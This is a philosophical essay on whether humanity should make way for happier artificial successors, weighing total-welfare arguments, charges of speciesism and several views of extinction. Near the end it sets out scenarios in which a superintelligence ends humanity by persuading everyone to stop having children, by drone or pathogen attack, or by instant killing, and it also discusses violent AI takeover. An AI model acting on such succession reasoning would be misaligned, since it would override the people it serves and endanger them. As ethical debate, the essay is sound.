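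The total view also gives little protection to people already alive. If 10 billion living people each lost half their welfare in the changeover, the one-time loss would be 40 billion, against a gain of 720 billion in every later generation. The view could justify even killing them. The philosopher Simon Knutsson (2017) describes a case, Suboptimal Earth, in which someone can kill everyone and replace them with beings whose total welfare would be very slightly higher. Traditional utilitarianism, which combines the total view with the claim that the right act is the one with the best results, implies that the killing would be right. It implies the same in his Suboptimal Paradise, where the people killed live without any suffering.

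Utilitarians can reply that mass killing is very unlikely to be the best option in practice, or that people do more good by following firm rules against killing. Knutsson answers that if killing everyone would in fact produce the most welfare, the theory still counts it as right, whatever rules people follow. The Swedish utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö has written warmly of humans stepping down in favour of wiser and happier beings, but Knutsson, who discusses him, knows of no passage in which he recommends killing anyone to bring this about. Shiller avoids the problem by excluding force and limiting his principle to cases where the living would lose little. The total view implies neither restriction, so he has to defend them separately.

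### Is there any reason to create happy beings?

All the gains in the table go to beings who would not otherwise exist. On a strict person-affecting view, morality concerns only what happens to people who exist anyway. The philosopher Jan Narveson's 1973 slogan was that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". On this view, nobody misses out if the artificial beings are never built, so the gain of 720 billion counts for nothing and only the loss to living people matters.

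This reply defeats the argument, but its implications are hard to accept. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), a paper on how humans and conscious machines might divide resources, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom point out that a strict view of this kind also gives people no reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. Shiller accepts that someone could consistently hold that we owe future generations very little, but he calls this an extreme view with few adherents.

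A more moderate view gives extra weight to people who already exist. In the example, even if their losses from the changeover counted ten times as much as other people's gains, the weighted losses would be 400 billion, still less than the 720 billion gained in the first generation alone. The weight would have to exceed eighteen to reverse the result, and be higher still if later generations counted too.

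*Eigenism* instead gives weight to how new lives connect to existing ones. It argues that a vast population of generic AIs would share almost none of humanity's history, projects or relationships. It therefore favors slow growth, in which AIs get significant autonomy only after they have become part of human society. A defender of Shiller could answer that people would design and teach the successors, who could inherit much of human history that way. It is also unclear why connection should matter so much to an impartial person. If explorers found a happy people on an unknown island, the islanders' welfare would count fully even though they shared none of our projects.

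Person-affecting views give nobody a reason to create happy machines or happy children. They leave both choices to what living people want. Supporters of humanity can therefore use these views to defend being allowed to have grandchildren, but not to argue that humanity ought to continue.

The philosopher Richard Kraut has defended this stronger belief by arguing that human life benefits those who live it. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) report in *Human Extinction and AI* that the bioethicist Timothy Murphy replied that such an argument "opens the door to the possible extinction of human life". If these benefits are the reason for human life to continue, and beings who were no longer human could have more of them, the same reason favours those beings.

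Many people hold that there is a strong reason not to create a miserable life but no corresponding reason to create a happy one. Philosophers call this the asymmetry. It may help Shiller's case, even though it looks like a good defence against it. Suppose that 2% of humans have lives so bad that it would have been better for them not to be born. In a population of 10 billion, that is 200 million people in every generation. By assumption, none of Shiller's successors would have such a life. The asymmetry then gives us a reason not to continue humanity and no reason for or against creating the successors, so it favours replacement.

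A supporter of the asymmetry can answer that having no successors would be just as good as having happy ones, and safer. Digital minds might suffer far more than any human can, and Shulman and Bostrom note that, on views of this kind, preventing that suffering would justify large losses for humans. They also describe versions in which happy lives can make up for miserable ones, which could support creating very many happy digital minds. So the asymmetry could support extinction with or without successors, depending on the version and on how likely the successors are to suffer, but it gives little support to carrying on as we are.

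### How much would living people lose?

Shiller's principle applies only when the sacrifice is "comparatively low". If that means low compared with a gain of 720 billion in every generation, almost any sacrifice qualifies, including forced childlessness for everyone alive. If the sacrifice must be small in itself, the principle may not apply to the many people for whom raising a family is one of the most important things in life.

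Shiller can reduce the burden by spreading it over many generations. If every woman had one child, each generation would be about half the size of the one before. Starting from 8 billion people, and counting thirty years to a generation, fewer than 8 million would remain after three centuries, and the last person would be born after about a thousand years. Almost everyone could be a parent, and most of the Earth's resources would still become available within a few generations.

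People would also lose the knowledge that humanity will go on after them. Someone who spends her life looking for a cure for a disease usually does so partly for patients who are not yet born. John Danaher supports Shiller on this point in *Why we should create artificial offspring*. He argues that artificial offspring could make our lives more meaningful, partly by providing a "collective afterlife", meaning human-like lives that continue after our own deaths. This is a reason to create artificial offspring, but people could do so and still have children.

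The promise not to use force causes a more practical difficulty. Suppose 99% of people accept Shiller's argument and stop having children, while the other 1% carry on. After a century or so, the world would contain only the second group and their descendants. If those 80 million people grew in number by 1% a year, there would be 8 billion humans again in about 460 years, many of them brought up by parents who had rejected the argument. Without force, Shiller's proposal leads to extinction only if practically everyone agrees, and otherwise humans and artificial beings share the world.

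If humanity were dying out anyway, living people would have little to lose. Lavazza and Vilaça recommend artificial successors only for this situation. They hold that humans collectively have intrinsic value and should be preserved. But if climate change or an incurable virus made extinction likely, they think robots could carry forward some of what was valuable in human life. In the example, the choice would be between 800 billion and nothing. *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a published commentary, raises the concern that the effort might be better spent on preventing extinction, but grants that planning only for success could be irresponsible. One can accept this plan and still reject Shiller's, because this one doesn't require anyone to make way for successors.

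### The utility monster and the case for sharing

Robert Nozick invented the utility monster in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) as an objection to utilitarianism. The monster gets far more happiness from any resource than other people lose by giving it up. Suppose a loaf of bread is worth 1 unit of welfare to a hungry person and 100 to the monster. Giving the loaf to the monster instead of the person makes total welfare 99 units higher. The same is true of every other loaf, so the monster gets them all and everyone else starves. Nozick thought this result absurd and concluded that any theory that implies it must be flawed.

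Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds could make the utility monster a real policy problem. They prefer the term "super-beneficiary", because "monster" is an insult to a being that would merely have a very good life. The energy that keeps one human alive for a month might keep ten digital minds running for a year, which is 120 times as much life. Digital minds might also copy themselves quickly, feel pleasures more intense than any human can, and never fall ill. They might think thousands of times faster than we do and so fit many years of experience into a single calendar year, although the extra speed would require extra hardware.

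A critique on the EA Forum, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that the paper conflates two ways in which digital minds could outweigh humans. One digital mind might benefit from resources more than any human could, or there might be a great many digital minds. A person can refuse to let humanity starve for the sake of one ecstatic being and still think it better to help fifty people than ten. Nozick's example therefore counts less against Shiller than it first appears to, because Shiller has in mind large numbers of beings with better lives and does not propose taking food from anyone.

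Even if digital minds use resources better, they do not need all the resources. Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies. Policy A gives everything to humans, policy B gives everything to super-beneficiaries, and policy C gives super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%. On the total view, they say, C is about 99.99% as good as B. From an ordinary human point of view, C may be at least 90% as good as A.

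The first figure is straightforward, because C gives up only one ten-thousandth of the resources. The second depends on how rich the world becomes. If digital minds made the economy a million times larger, the human share of 0.01% would be worth a hundred times everything humanity has today. If the economy did not grow, 0.01% of the resources that support 10 billion people would support only a million.

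Shiller writes about the Earth's present resources, which makes sharing harder to defend, but keeping a small human population would still reduce total welfare very little. On the table's numbers, reserving 1% of the resources for humans would support 100 million people and lower the total only from 800 billion to about 793 billion. Reserving half would support 5 billion people and lower the total to 440 billion. With fixed resources, sharing therefore preserves nearly all the gain only if humanity becomes much smaller than it is now.

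Shiller concedes part of this. When he discusses the objection that humans add to the world's diversity, he says that keeping "a token number of human beings" in small communities would fit the spirit of his proposal. Shulman and Bostrom go much further, hoping for a greatly flourishing human population that keeps its property and some of its privileges.

A strict defender of the total view could say that the percentages are misleading. If the economy grew a millionfold and could support a million times as many artificial beings, 0.01% of it would be enough for five trillion of them. On the total view, giving that share to humans would mean forgoing five trillion excellent lives. Shulman and Bostrom recommend C partly as a precaution against being wrong about ethics, and partly because people with different values could agree to it. They do not claim that it is the best policy on the total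 view. The precaution seems a good reason, because someone who is 99% sure of the total view would be giving up one ten-thousandth of what that view values to avoid losing nearly everything if a more human-centred view is correct.

The philosopher Nicholas Agar suggests that it would be safer not to create such beings, because once they existed they would have the strongest claim to everything. Shulman and Bostrom give an example of how this could happen without malice. If a government paid every citizen the same basic income, and digital minds were citizens who could copy themselves, each payment would shrink as their numbers grew, until it could support a digital mind but not a human. If the government instead spent the money wherever it did the most good, it would pay for a year of life for a digital mind before a day of life for a human.

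They reply that societies could limit copying without being prejudiced. If humans could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would probably restrict the practice or require parents to show that they could support the children. People who would accept such a rule for themselves can fairly apply it to digital minds. A separate problem is whether far more capable beings would keep obeying the rule.

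### Would the argument also apply between humans?

Shiller compares his principle with the bioethicist Julian Savulescu's principle of procreative beneficence, under which parents should choose, from the children they could have, the one who can expect the best life. Shiller extends the idea from one family's choice to whole populations. Because his principle does not mention machines or species, it seems to apply between groups of humans too. Suppose that people born in one region can expect a welfare of 6, people born in another can expect 8, and both groups use the same amount of resources. By the same reasoning, the first group should stop having children and leave its land to the second.

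The total view does not always favour the better-off group. Suppose a rich person has a welfare of 8 and uses ten units of resources, while a poorer person has a welfare of 6 and uses one. Ten units of resources then produce 8 units of welfare among the rich and 60 among the poor, so on this view the rich should make way, which hardly anybody would accept either.

A defender of Shiller can answer that most differences in welfare between human groups come from circumstances people can change, so it would be better to improve life in the poorer region than to empty it. Telling one group to die out would also humiliate and endanger its living members, whereas a decision by the whole species would single nobody out. Finally, Shiller's principle requires a great improvement for a small sacrifice, which rules out replacing people for a slight gain.

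These answers cover most realistic cases, but not all possible ones. Imagine a small community with an incurable inherited condition that makes its members' lives considerably worse, though still well worth living. Many people would say that its members may choose to have no more children, but not that they ought to die out so that happier people can have their land. If that is right, the prospect of better lives with little sacrifice does not show that a population should make way. Shiller might accept that the community should make way, since he doubts, when discussing diversity, that it is fair to create people who will be worse off just to make the world more varied. But anyone who finds that conclusion unacceptable has a reason to doubt that humanity should make way.

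The same reasoning would also apply to the successors. If the first artificial beings have a welfare of 16 and engineers later learn to build beings with a welfare of 20, the first ones should make way too. A defender can say that this is no worse than one generation following another, as long as each lives out its life in comfort. But Shiller thinks the case for replacement is stronger because it might create a perpetual utopia, and the beings who lived there could expect to be told eventually that they should make way for better ones.

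## Is it a prejudice to prefer our own kind?

In 2015 Larry Page, then the head of Google, called Elon Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over the digital beings of the future. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) places the exchange at a three-day party for Musk's 44th birthday at a California resort. The physicist Max Tegmark, who was a guest, recalls in *Life 3.0* (2017) that Page argued that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and objected to anyone who treats a form of life as inferior just because it is silicon-based. Musk replied, *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'*, which Fox Business used as the headline of its report on Walter Isaacson's biography of him. Isaacson dates the quarrel to Musk's birthday party in 2013.

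Musk repeated the story in court in April 2026, during his lawsuit against OpenAI. He told the jury that OpenAI exists because Page called him a specieist (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). He had a motive for saying so, since he was accusing OpenAI of betraying its original mission to benefit humanity. Fortune (2023) attributes the end of the friendship mainly to Musk's hiring of the researcher Ilya Sutskever away from Google.

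### What Singer meant by speciesism

Page took his insult from the debate about animals. Richard Ryder, a British psychologist who had given up experimenting on animals, coined the word "speciesism", and the philosopher Peter Singer popularised it in *Animal Liberation* (1975), according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Singer used it to mean a bias towards the interests of one's own species.

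Singer, in *All Animals are Equal*, points out that people differ in intelligence, strength and even how much pleasure and pain they can feel. If equality depended on people being equal in fact, we would have to give it up. He understands equality as a rule about how to treat interests, so the same amount of pain counts the same, whoever feels it. The rule doesn't require treating pigs and people identically, since a pig has no interest in voting, but it does forbid ignoring a pig's pain just because the pig isn't human.

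We can set out the charge as an argument by analogy with racism:

1. It is wrong to give people's interests less weight because of their race.
2. It is wrong because race has no bearing on how much an interest matters.
3. Species has no bearing on it either, and neither does the material a mind runs on.
4. Therefore it is wrong to give a being's interests less weight because it belongs to another species or runs on silicon.

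This doesn't yet show that Musk is prejudiced. Singer's rule protects beings that have interests, and the digital beings Page had in mind did not exist. Someone who hopes they never exist is not ignoring anyone's pain. To condemn Musk's preference, Page would also have to hold that it is wrong to care what kind of beings the future contains if their lives would go equally well.

A racial example makes this extra claim more plausible than it first sounds. A man might wish nobody any harm and give everyone's interests equal weight, but hope that most people in 2150 will be white. Most of us would call his hope racist, even though it wrongs no one in particular. Someone who hopes that the people of 2150 will be human needs to explain why that hope is different. Replying that every group is entitled to object to being killed or sterilised doesn't explain it, because that is also true of every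 race, and the man's hope concerns only who will be born.

### Williams on importance to us

The philosopher Bernard Williams (2006), in *The Human Prejudice*, replies that people who favour humans may believe only that humans are more important *to us*, which is unsurprising because we are the ones asking the question. They need not believe that humans are more important than other creatures in any absolute sense. The universe has no point of view, so nothing is important or unimportant to it.

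Williams thinks people make the same mistake when they feel that the size of the universe makes human life insignificant. He recalls that the philosopher Frank Ramsey was less impressed by that size than some of his friends were. Verdon's "will of the universe" would be another example.

A racist could also say that white people are more important to him. Williams answers that racists and sexists have seldom relied on this. When challenged, they claimed that black people or women were less intelligent or less moral. These claims were false and served to keep the people who made them in power. We don't justify our preference for humans with claims of that kind. If we hear that human beings are in a burning building, we try to rescue them without first asking how clever they are. Williams admits that this difference does not prove the preference innocent, since a critic could say that a prejudice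 nobody even tries to justify must go very deep.

Williams also asks his opponents for reasons. Singer holds that killing a person is worse than killing most animals because persons are self-aware and rational. Williams asks why those properties should count when being human does not. If they count because we value them, then being human should count too, since we also value that. If they count because the universe is simply better for containing them, the argument relies on absolute importance again. This is a good reply to anyone who ranks beings by intelligence. It works less well against Singer's concern with suffering, because a creature's pain matters to the creature itself, even if it doesn't matter to us or have absolute importance.

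Williams then imagines several kinds of aliens. If they came to eat us, we would defend ourselves, and it would be crazy to start by debating their rights. If they were kind but unforgettably disgusting, and wanted to live very close to us, the choice would be harder. In another case, the aliens are pleasant to look at, benevolent, and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much attachment to one's own species or culture causes trouble, and they offer to remove our attachment painlessly.

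In Williams's last case, fair-minded and far-sighted aliens conclude that things will never go well in this part of the universe until humanity is gone. People who accept only principles that every rational being could share might have to agree, and they could not be sure that any reluctance they felt was better than self-serving prejudice. Williams writes that the only question left then seems to be "Which side are you on?" Shiller similarly concludes that humanity should make way for beings with better lives, but rules out force.

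Williams defends loyalty to one's species, which he thinks is a moral idea we already use whenever we help someone just because they are human. We seldom need to spell it out, because no other animal can argue with us about it. Artificial beings might be able to argue with us, as his aliens can. He warns that anyone who thinks the only question is how we should treat such aliens has seriously underestimated the problem.

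Williams compares the humans who resist the aliens with an ethnic group, such as the Basques, defending its identity against a larger group that wants to absorb it. The comparison helps to show that loyalty to a group can be decent, but it is risky for him because it also brings loyalty to humanity closer to racial loyalty. Williams grants that lies and violence often accompany such loyalties. He could say that the man who hopes for a white future probably believes falsehoods about other races. But if the man has no such beliefs, Williams gives us little reason to condemn him.

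### The replies of Singer and Savulescu

Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, quotes Singer as saying that the courageous answer to Williams's closing question is "I'm on the side that does what is right." Singer thinks it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge would find it necessary to remove humanity. But if removing humanity were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, he thinks we should reject the instinct to side with our own species, just as we should reject the instinct to side with our own tribe.

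They also disagree about impartiality. Many utilitarians use the idea of an ideal observer, who knows of all the suffering in the world and gives all of it equal weight. Williams replies that anyone who really took on so much suffering, even for a few seconds, would find it unbearable and want to annihilate the planet. Singer and the bioethicist Julian Savulescu object that this observer leaves out all the happiness. Grau defends Williams by suggesting that no amount of happiness would console someone in such torment. But being overwhelmed by suffering does not make someone's judgment right. Impartial people have to compare the suffering and happiness of others, and they can do that without feeling all of it at once.

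Savulescu wrote the most detailed criticism, *The Human Prejudice and the Moral Status of Enhanced Beings*. He argues that the difference Williams finds between racism and favouring humans is an accident of history. He imagines racists who offer no false theories and simply prefer their own race, and says they would still be wrong. Grau answers that Williams was describing how these attitudes work in real life. That is a fair reading of Williams, but it doesn't show whether a plain preference for humans is acceptable, because Savulescu's imaginary racists also have a plain preference for their own kind.

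Savulescu also calls species an arbitrary category, since it depends on chromosomes or on who can breed with whom. He thinks that if we discovered that half the people around us were made of silicon, and always had been, we would not much mind. He infers that species does not matter to us. Grau instead concludes that we care about the everyday idea of a human being, which is older than genetics, and that we would still think of our silicon neighbours as human.

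Grau's answer protects Williams, but it also makes machines harder to exclude. If the silicon neighbours count as human because they grow up, talk, work and grieve with everyone else, then an artificial being that did the same might also come to count, since the everyday idea of a human being has no fixed biological boundary.

Savulescu's own position is uncomfortable too. He believes that moral status depends on mental capacities and comes in degrees, and Grau quotes him as accepting that, on this view, smarter people have more of a right to live. If superior beings tried to kill us to make a better world, Savulescu would let us resist out of self-interest, even if they were morally right. But few people fighting for their children's lives would think they were acting immorally.

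### Do we prefer humans, or persons?

Many apparent cases of speciesism may be explained more simply as a preference for persons, meaning roughly beings that are rational and aware of themselves as existing over time. *The Moral Significance of Animal Suffering*, an Oxford blog post about a lecture by the philosopher Shelly Kagan, makes this argument using the example of Superman. He belongs to another species, yet nobody thinks he matters less.

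In *What's wrong with speciesism?*, Kagan (2016) says he was long persuaded by Singer's charge that speciesism is a mere prejudice, but now thinks Singer fails to establish it. He also thinks most of us are not speciesists. He attributes to us a view he calls modal personism, which gives special weight to persons and to beings that could have been persons. A human born with severe brain damage may never become a person but could have been one, whereas a mouse could not.

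In *On 'Modal Personism'*, Jeff McMahan doubts that this category is drawn in the right place. He argues that including beings that still have the potential to become persons has implausible implications about abortion and the status of certain animals, while excluding them leaves very few beings in the category.

Kagan's view provides no defence of humanity's place in the future. Artificial beings that were rational and self-aware would be persons, so a preference for persons would give them the same standing as us.

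Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, use two rescue cases to separate a preference for humans from a preference for persons. In the first, a building is on fire, with a permanently unconscious human in one room and a benevolent extraterrestrial, who is a person, in another. There is time to save only one. They think we ought to save the extraterrestrial. In the second case, the human is also a person, and they suggest that we may save the human. If they are right about both cases, being human counts for something, but much less than being a person.

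McMahan doubts that belonging to the same species matters morally in the way that a friendship does, because it is a biological fact that links each of us to billions of strangers. According to Pugh and colleagues, he adds that even if it did matter, it would justify doing only "marginally more" for humans than for others. A defender of humanity therefore has to find something in the relation between humans that is worth being loyal to.

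### Kinship

The AI researcher Nina Panickssery explains why she is not a successionist by starting with her family. She would not have her relatives killed or sterilised so that smarter, kinder and happier people could replace them. She concedes that it would be hard to justify a definition of value on which only biological humans count. But she prefers her own kind, and says successionists ask her to disregard this preference altogether.

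She is content for humans to become something very different, much as our ape ancestors became us, if each generation has children of its own and approves of how they differ from it. She then imagines chimpanzees who raise llamas for meat. The llamas eventually become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. Better beings inherit the Earth in both stories, but the llamas are not descended from the apes they replace.

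Panickssery says that her preference is biological, which explains it but does not justify it. We may also have a biological urge to hurt our rivals, and we try to control that. A better justification is the value of family relationships, which hardly anyone would want to give up.

Kinship in this sense does well on the racial test. A woman who wants grandchildren has no reason to care about their race, because a mixed-race grandchild is as much her grandchild as any other. But if we stretch kinship to mean shared genes, favouring others in proportion to their genetic closeness would lead to mild racial preferences, because people whose ancestors come from the same region tend to have slightly more recent common ancestors than people from different continents.

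But if kinship means only family, it is not obviously a reason to favour the whole of humanity. My love for my daughter doesn't give me a special tie to a stranger's daughter. Panickssery answers that nearly everyone has people they love in this way, so their separate preferences align. On this account, Team Human is an alliance of families whose members can work together without any loyalty to *Homo sapiens* as such.

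### Shared history and a shared form of life

Pugh and colleagues think the best ground for partiality is shared history. Humans developed, over a very long time and only with one another, the capacities that make them persons. A shared past can make things precious. Their example is a battered dining table that a family keeps because of the memorable conversations they had around it, even though a new one would be better.

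Pugh and colleagues address the racial objection directly. You may save your drowning brother instead of two strangers, but you may not save one stranger instead of two because he is of your race. One answer they consider is the philosopher John Cottingham's. He accepts partiality only where it has a place in any plausible plan for human flourishing, and he thinks racial partiality fails this condition because people flourish more without it. Pugh and colleagues worry that this makes the wrongness of racism depend on how things happen to turn out. They prefer to ask whether the relationship is valuable for its own sake.

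Appealing to shared history doesn't completely avoid the difficulty, because nations and ethnic groups have histories too, and some philosophers defend favouring one's compatriots on this ground. Shared history also gives no permanent reason to exclude machines. AIs played no part in human evolution, but if they lived and worked with people for the next thousand years, they would have a share in that history. Pugh and colleagues themselves say that shared history gives us only weak reasons to favour humans, and think these reasons apply only once we have met our duties to all persons, human or not.

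The philosopher Shannon Vallor, who wrote *The AI Mirror* (2024), offers a reason for preferring our own kind that fits humanity as a whole much better. She holds that morality grows out of a particular form of life. Ideas such as care, courage and fairness get their meaning from the fact that humans are social animals who are easily hurt and depend on one another. On this view, there is no pure, universal morality at which beings completely unlike us could simply be better than we are.

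Preferring those who share our form of life gives no support to racial preference, because people of every race are born helpless, need others, fall ill and die. It does exclude most machines, even ones trained on everything humans have written, because training on text about hunger and grief does not make a machine able to go hungry or lose someone. It might also exclude some of our own descendants. People who never aged or fell ill, and who needed nobody's help, would live a different kind of life, even if they were born to human parents.

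Vallor has a strong reply to the claim that machines would be morally superior, but a weaker one to the claim that they would be happier. Even if human needs gave rise to morality, people can apply it to creatures whose lives are very different from ours. We can tell that a whale is suffering without sharing its way of life, and perhaps we could also tell that an artificial being was flourishing.

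### Values that hold for one species

In *Humanity's End* (2010), Nicholas Agar argues against radical enhancement, meaning changes that would take people far beyond the normal human range. He defends what he calls species-relativism, the view that some experiences and ways of living that members of one species rightly value may have no value for members of another. On this view, a posthuman and a human might each be right to prefer their own kind of life. Agar can therefore accept enthusiasts' prediction that we would be glad of the change once it had happened, and still deny that this gives us a reason to change.

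Racial preference can't be defended in the same way, because no values hold only for one race. People of different races have the same basic needs and emotions and can come to love the same things. Cultural differences are a better parallel. A person may reasonably care more about the songs and jokes of her own culture than about those of another, and few people would think this wrong unless she treated outsiders unfairly.

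The weak point of Agar's view is its reliance on species. What a being can reasonably value depends on its psychology, and species is only a rough guide to that. An AI that had learned to love music and friendship as we do would be psychologically closer to us than a greatly altered descendant who cared for neither.

Species-relativism also gives the successors no reason to respect our preference. If we may prefer human life because we are human, they may prefer their own kind of life on the same grounds. The view answers the charge that our preference is a mistake, but it doesn't settle what should happen when both kinds of being want the same planet.

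### Why should partiality stop at biology?

The economist Robin Hanson challenges all these defences by asking why, if we may be partial to those who come after us, we should favour only those who carry our genes. We inherit a great deal from people who are not our ancestors, including our languages, laws and sciences, and AIs trained on human culture inherit much of this too. Hanson also points out that our biological descendants will change, and a human born ten thousand years from now may find our values as strange as any machine would.

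Adoption shows that he is partly right. Adoptive parents share no recent ancestry with their children and love them no less, so this sort of love doesn't require a biological tie. But the bond in adoption comes from years of caring for a particular child. A company that trains an AI on the writings of millions of strangers has not formed such a bond with it, and neither have the strangers. Some people may come to love particular AIs, which would give them the same sort of reason for partiality that parents have.

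Even so, the comparison with adoption doesn't support replacing humans with AIs. Parents who adopt a child have no new reason to give up the children they already have. If we should think of AIs as part of the family, the natural conclusion is that humans and AIs should share the future.

His point about distant descendants is harder to answer. If I care about my descendants because they will resemble me, I should care less as the resemblance fades. Panickssery's version avoids this problem because each generation cares about the next, so nobody has to care about strangers ten thousand years away. But it gives people today only a limited interest in who is alive then, and so little reason to insist that they be human.

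### The alien fleet

The blogger Scott Alexander (2024), in *Should The Future Be Human?*, describes a case in which almost everyone sides with humanity. Scientists detect a huge alien fleet on its way to Earth, and learn from intercepted messages that the aliens plan to kill everyone and take the planet's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are and presumably conscious, with hopes and dreams. Alexander bets that even Page would say we should use a clever trick to defeat them if we had one.

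Alexander then asks whether that would be speciesist, and compares the situation to the European settlement of America. Nobody would call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. He concludes that the basic rights to life, liberty and property matter more than which side is more advanced, and that aliens who wanted to kill us would not be as superior as they thought.

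The example is persuasive, but it doesn't show that we may prefer our own kind. If the fleet were heading for another inhabited planet, whose people had no connection with us, we would think that they too had every right to use the trick, and we might feel obliged to help them. So our reaction comes from what the aliens are doing, and would be much the same whoever their victims were.

This is why the fleet example applies to a violent takeover but very little to peaceful inheritance. Alexander accepts the difference. He says he would be most willing to see AI replace us if it did not want to do so by force, and he would also want the AIs to have certain traits, including consciousness. Someone who objects even to peaceful replacement needs one of the other grounds.

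### How much should our own kind count?

We can express partiality as a number. Let H be the total welfare in a future with humans, and S the total in a future with successors. Someone who multiplies human welfare by a weight w will prefer the human future if

w × H > S, or in other words, if w > S / H

In the earlier comparison between 10 billion humans and 50 billion artificial beings, H was 80 billion and S was 800 billion, so the weight has to be more than 10 for humans to win. That is much more than the weight of just over 2 required to save a brother instead of two strangers. If McMahan's "marginally more" means a weight of 1.1, humans win only when the successors' total is less than 10% larger than ours.

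Enough successors will outweigh humans at any finite weight. A weight of 20 favors humans at first, because 20 times 80 billion is 1,600 billion and S is only 800 billion. With ten times as many artificial beings, S would be 8,000 billion, and the weight would have to exceed 100. If they spread to other stars, it might have to be in the billions. An infinite weight would avoid this, but it would imply that we should let any number of conscious beings suffer to spare one human a headache.

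Most people think that couples may have children, even though the money it takes to raise a child in a rich country could probably save dozens of lives if given to an effective charity. They think people are entitled to make certain choices about their own lives, such as whether to have a family, even when a different choice would do more good. This view doesn't depend on counting one's own child as worth dozens of others, and they wouldn't abandon it if charities became ten times as effective. If people are free in this way to go on having children, they may do so no matter how many happy beings could exist in those children's place.

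Singer would disagree, since he has long argued that people in rich countries should give away much more than they do. Even for those who accept the permission, it has limits. Parents may spend their savings on their own child, but not take another child's food. A permission to continue the human line would likewise not allow people to enslave conscious machines or leave them to die. The permission is strongest while the successors are only a possibility. Once billions of them exist and need some of what we have, they have claims of their own, and humans could no longer justify keeping everything just by appealing to their right to have families.

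### A permission or a duty?

The grounds for partiality are much better at showing that we may prefer humans than that we must. People can have duties to those they are close to. Most of us think a father who let his daughter drown to save a stranger would have wronged her, and someone who helped violent machines kill his neighbours would be betraying them as well as treating them unjustly. But these are duties to particular people who already exist, and nobody owes it to a possible grandchild to bring that grandchild into existence.

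Suppose everyone now alive came to feel about artificial beings as Moravec does, and freely decided to have no more children. Kinship could not make this wrong, because no parent would lose a grandchild they wanted. A shared history may be worth treasuring, but it is hard to see why people who no longer treasured it would be obliged to prolong it. Anyone who thinks this decision would still be wrong needs to show that humanity has value that does not depend on anyone's attachment to it.

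If we are only permitted, not required, to prefer our own kind, then Page is free to prefer digital life and Musk is free to prefer humans, but neither may make the choice for everyone else. Page's preference doesn't entitle him to build machines that will end other people's families against their will, however happy the machines would be. Likewise, those who want human descendants can't accuse someone of treason just because he would be glad to see the world pass to something else.

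## What would be lost if humanity ended and something better followed?

If nobody alive still wants humanity to go on, partiality gives no reason to object to scenario C, the peaceful inheritance. Anyone who thinks that outcome would be terrible anyway has to explain what would be lost and why the successors could not provide it.

### Three positions on extinction

Émile Torres distinguishes Going Extinct, the process by which the last people disappear, from Being Extinct, the state afterwards in which there are no people. Dying and being dead differ in the same way, and a person can dread one without dreading the other. Nearly everyone agrees that going extinct is bad if it makes people suffer or cuts their lives short. Theories differ over what else, if anything, makes extinction bad.

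On equivalence views, extinction is only as bad as the way it happens, so if people chose to stop having children and nobody suffered, nothing bad would have happened. Torres holds this view, with some qualifications.

Further-loss views hold that the absence of people afterwards is also bad. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because killing the last 1% would also prevent everything humanity might still have done. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick saw nothing obviously wrong with one person's celibacy, but called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

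Pro-extinctionists prefer human extinction to human survival. They include pessimists about human life and environmentalists who object to the damage humans do to other species. Most rule out killing. David Benatar, who argues that coming into existence is always a harm, accepts a "dying-extinction", in which people stop having children, but not a "killing-extinction".

In a 2025 paper in the Canadian Journal of Bioethics, Torres applies the three positions to different ways a superintelligence could end humanity. In one, it persuades everyone that Benatar is right, and humanity dies out over about 120 years. In another, it attacks with drones or pathogens while wrecking the systems that supply money and food. In a third, it kills everyone instantly, without pain or warning.

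Equivalence theorists have no objection to the first version if the machine uses honest arguments, and they regard the attack as the worst catastrophe possible. They disagree about instant death, because some of them agree with Epicurus that death does not harm the person who dies. Torres adds that dying out could cause a kind of suffering that other disasters do not, since nobody could take comfort in the thought that life would go on without them. Further-loss theorists think all three versions are very bad. Most pro-extinctionists would welcome the first version and condemn the attack, but would say that the situation improves once nobody is left.

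Some further-loss theorists rely on an estimate that at least 10^58 people could one day live. Compared with the loss of that many lives, how humanity goes extinct hardly matters. But these people would be digital, living in simulations on enormous computers, so anyone who wants to prevent extinction for their sake cannot object to successors merely for not being biological.

Torres considers only a superintelligence with no moral worth of its own in the further-loss part of the argument. Whether humanity leaves happy, conscious heirs, as in scenarios C and D, matters little to an equivalence theorist but a great deal to a further-loss theorist.

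| Position | C. Peaceful inheritance | D. Violent takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Not bad, unless the last people suffer from it | The worst possible catastrophe |
| Further-loss | Bad if humans take something with them that the AIs cannot supply | Bad because of the killing, and also because of whatever the AIs cannot supply |
| Pro-extinctionist | Better than human survival, though not always a good outcome | A terrible process, followed by an improvement |

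The pro-extinctionist row covers people who want opposite things. Derek Shiller would welcome the successors in C. Benatar would presumably regret them if they could feel any pain, because he thinks pain is a reason against bringing someone into existence, but the pleasure they would otherwise miss is not a reason for it. An environmentalist's view would depend on what the AIs planned to do with the forests.

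### How do people judge extinction?

In *The psychology of existential risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) presented a version of Parfit's comparison to 2,507 people, who were members of the British and American public and British students. Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity and one that kills everyone. They thought that people should prevent extinction, but they did not generally find it uniquely bad. That is, they did not generally see a greater difference between 80% and everyone dying than between nobody and 80% dying.

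More people found extinction uniquely bad when the researchers changed the victims to an animal species, made the catastrophe cause infertility instead of death, or asked participants to think about the long-term consequences. People also found extinction uniquely bad when it meant forgoing a utopian future. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people usually focus on the immediate deaths.

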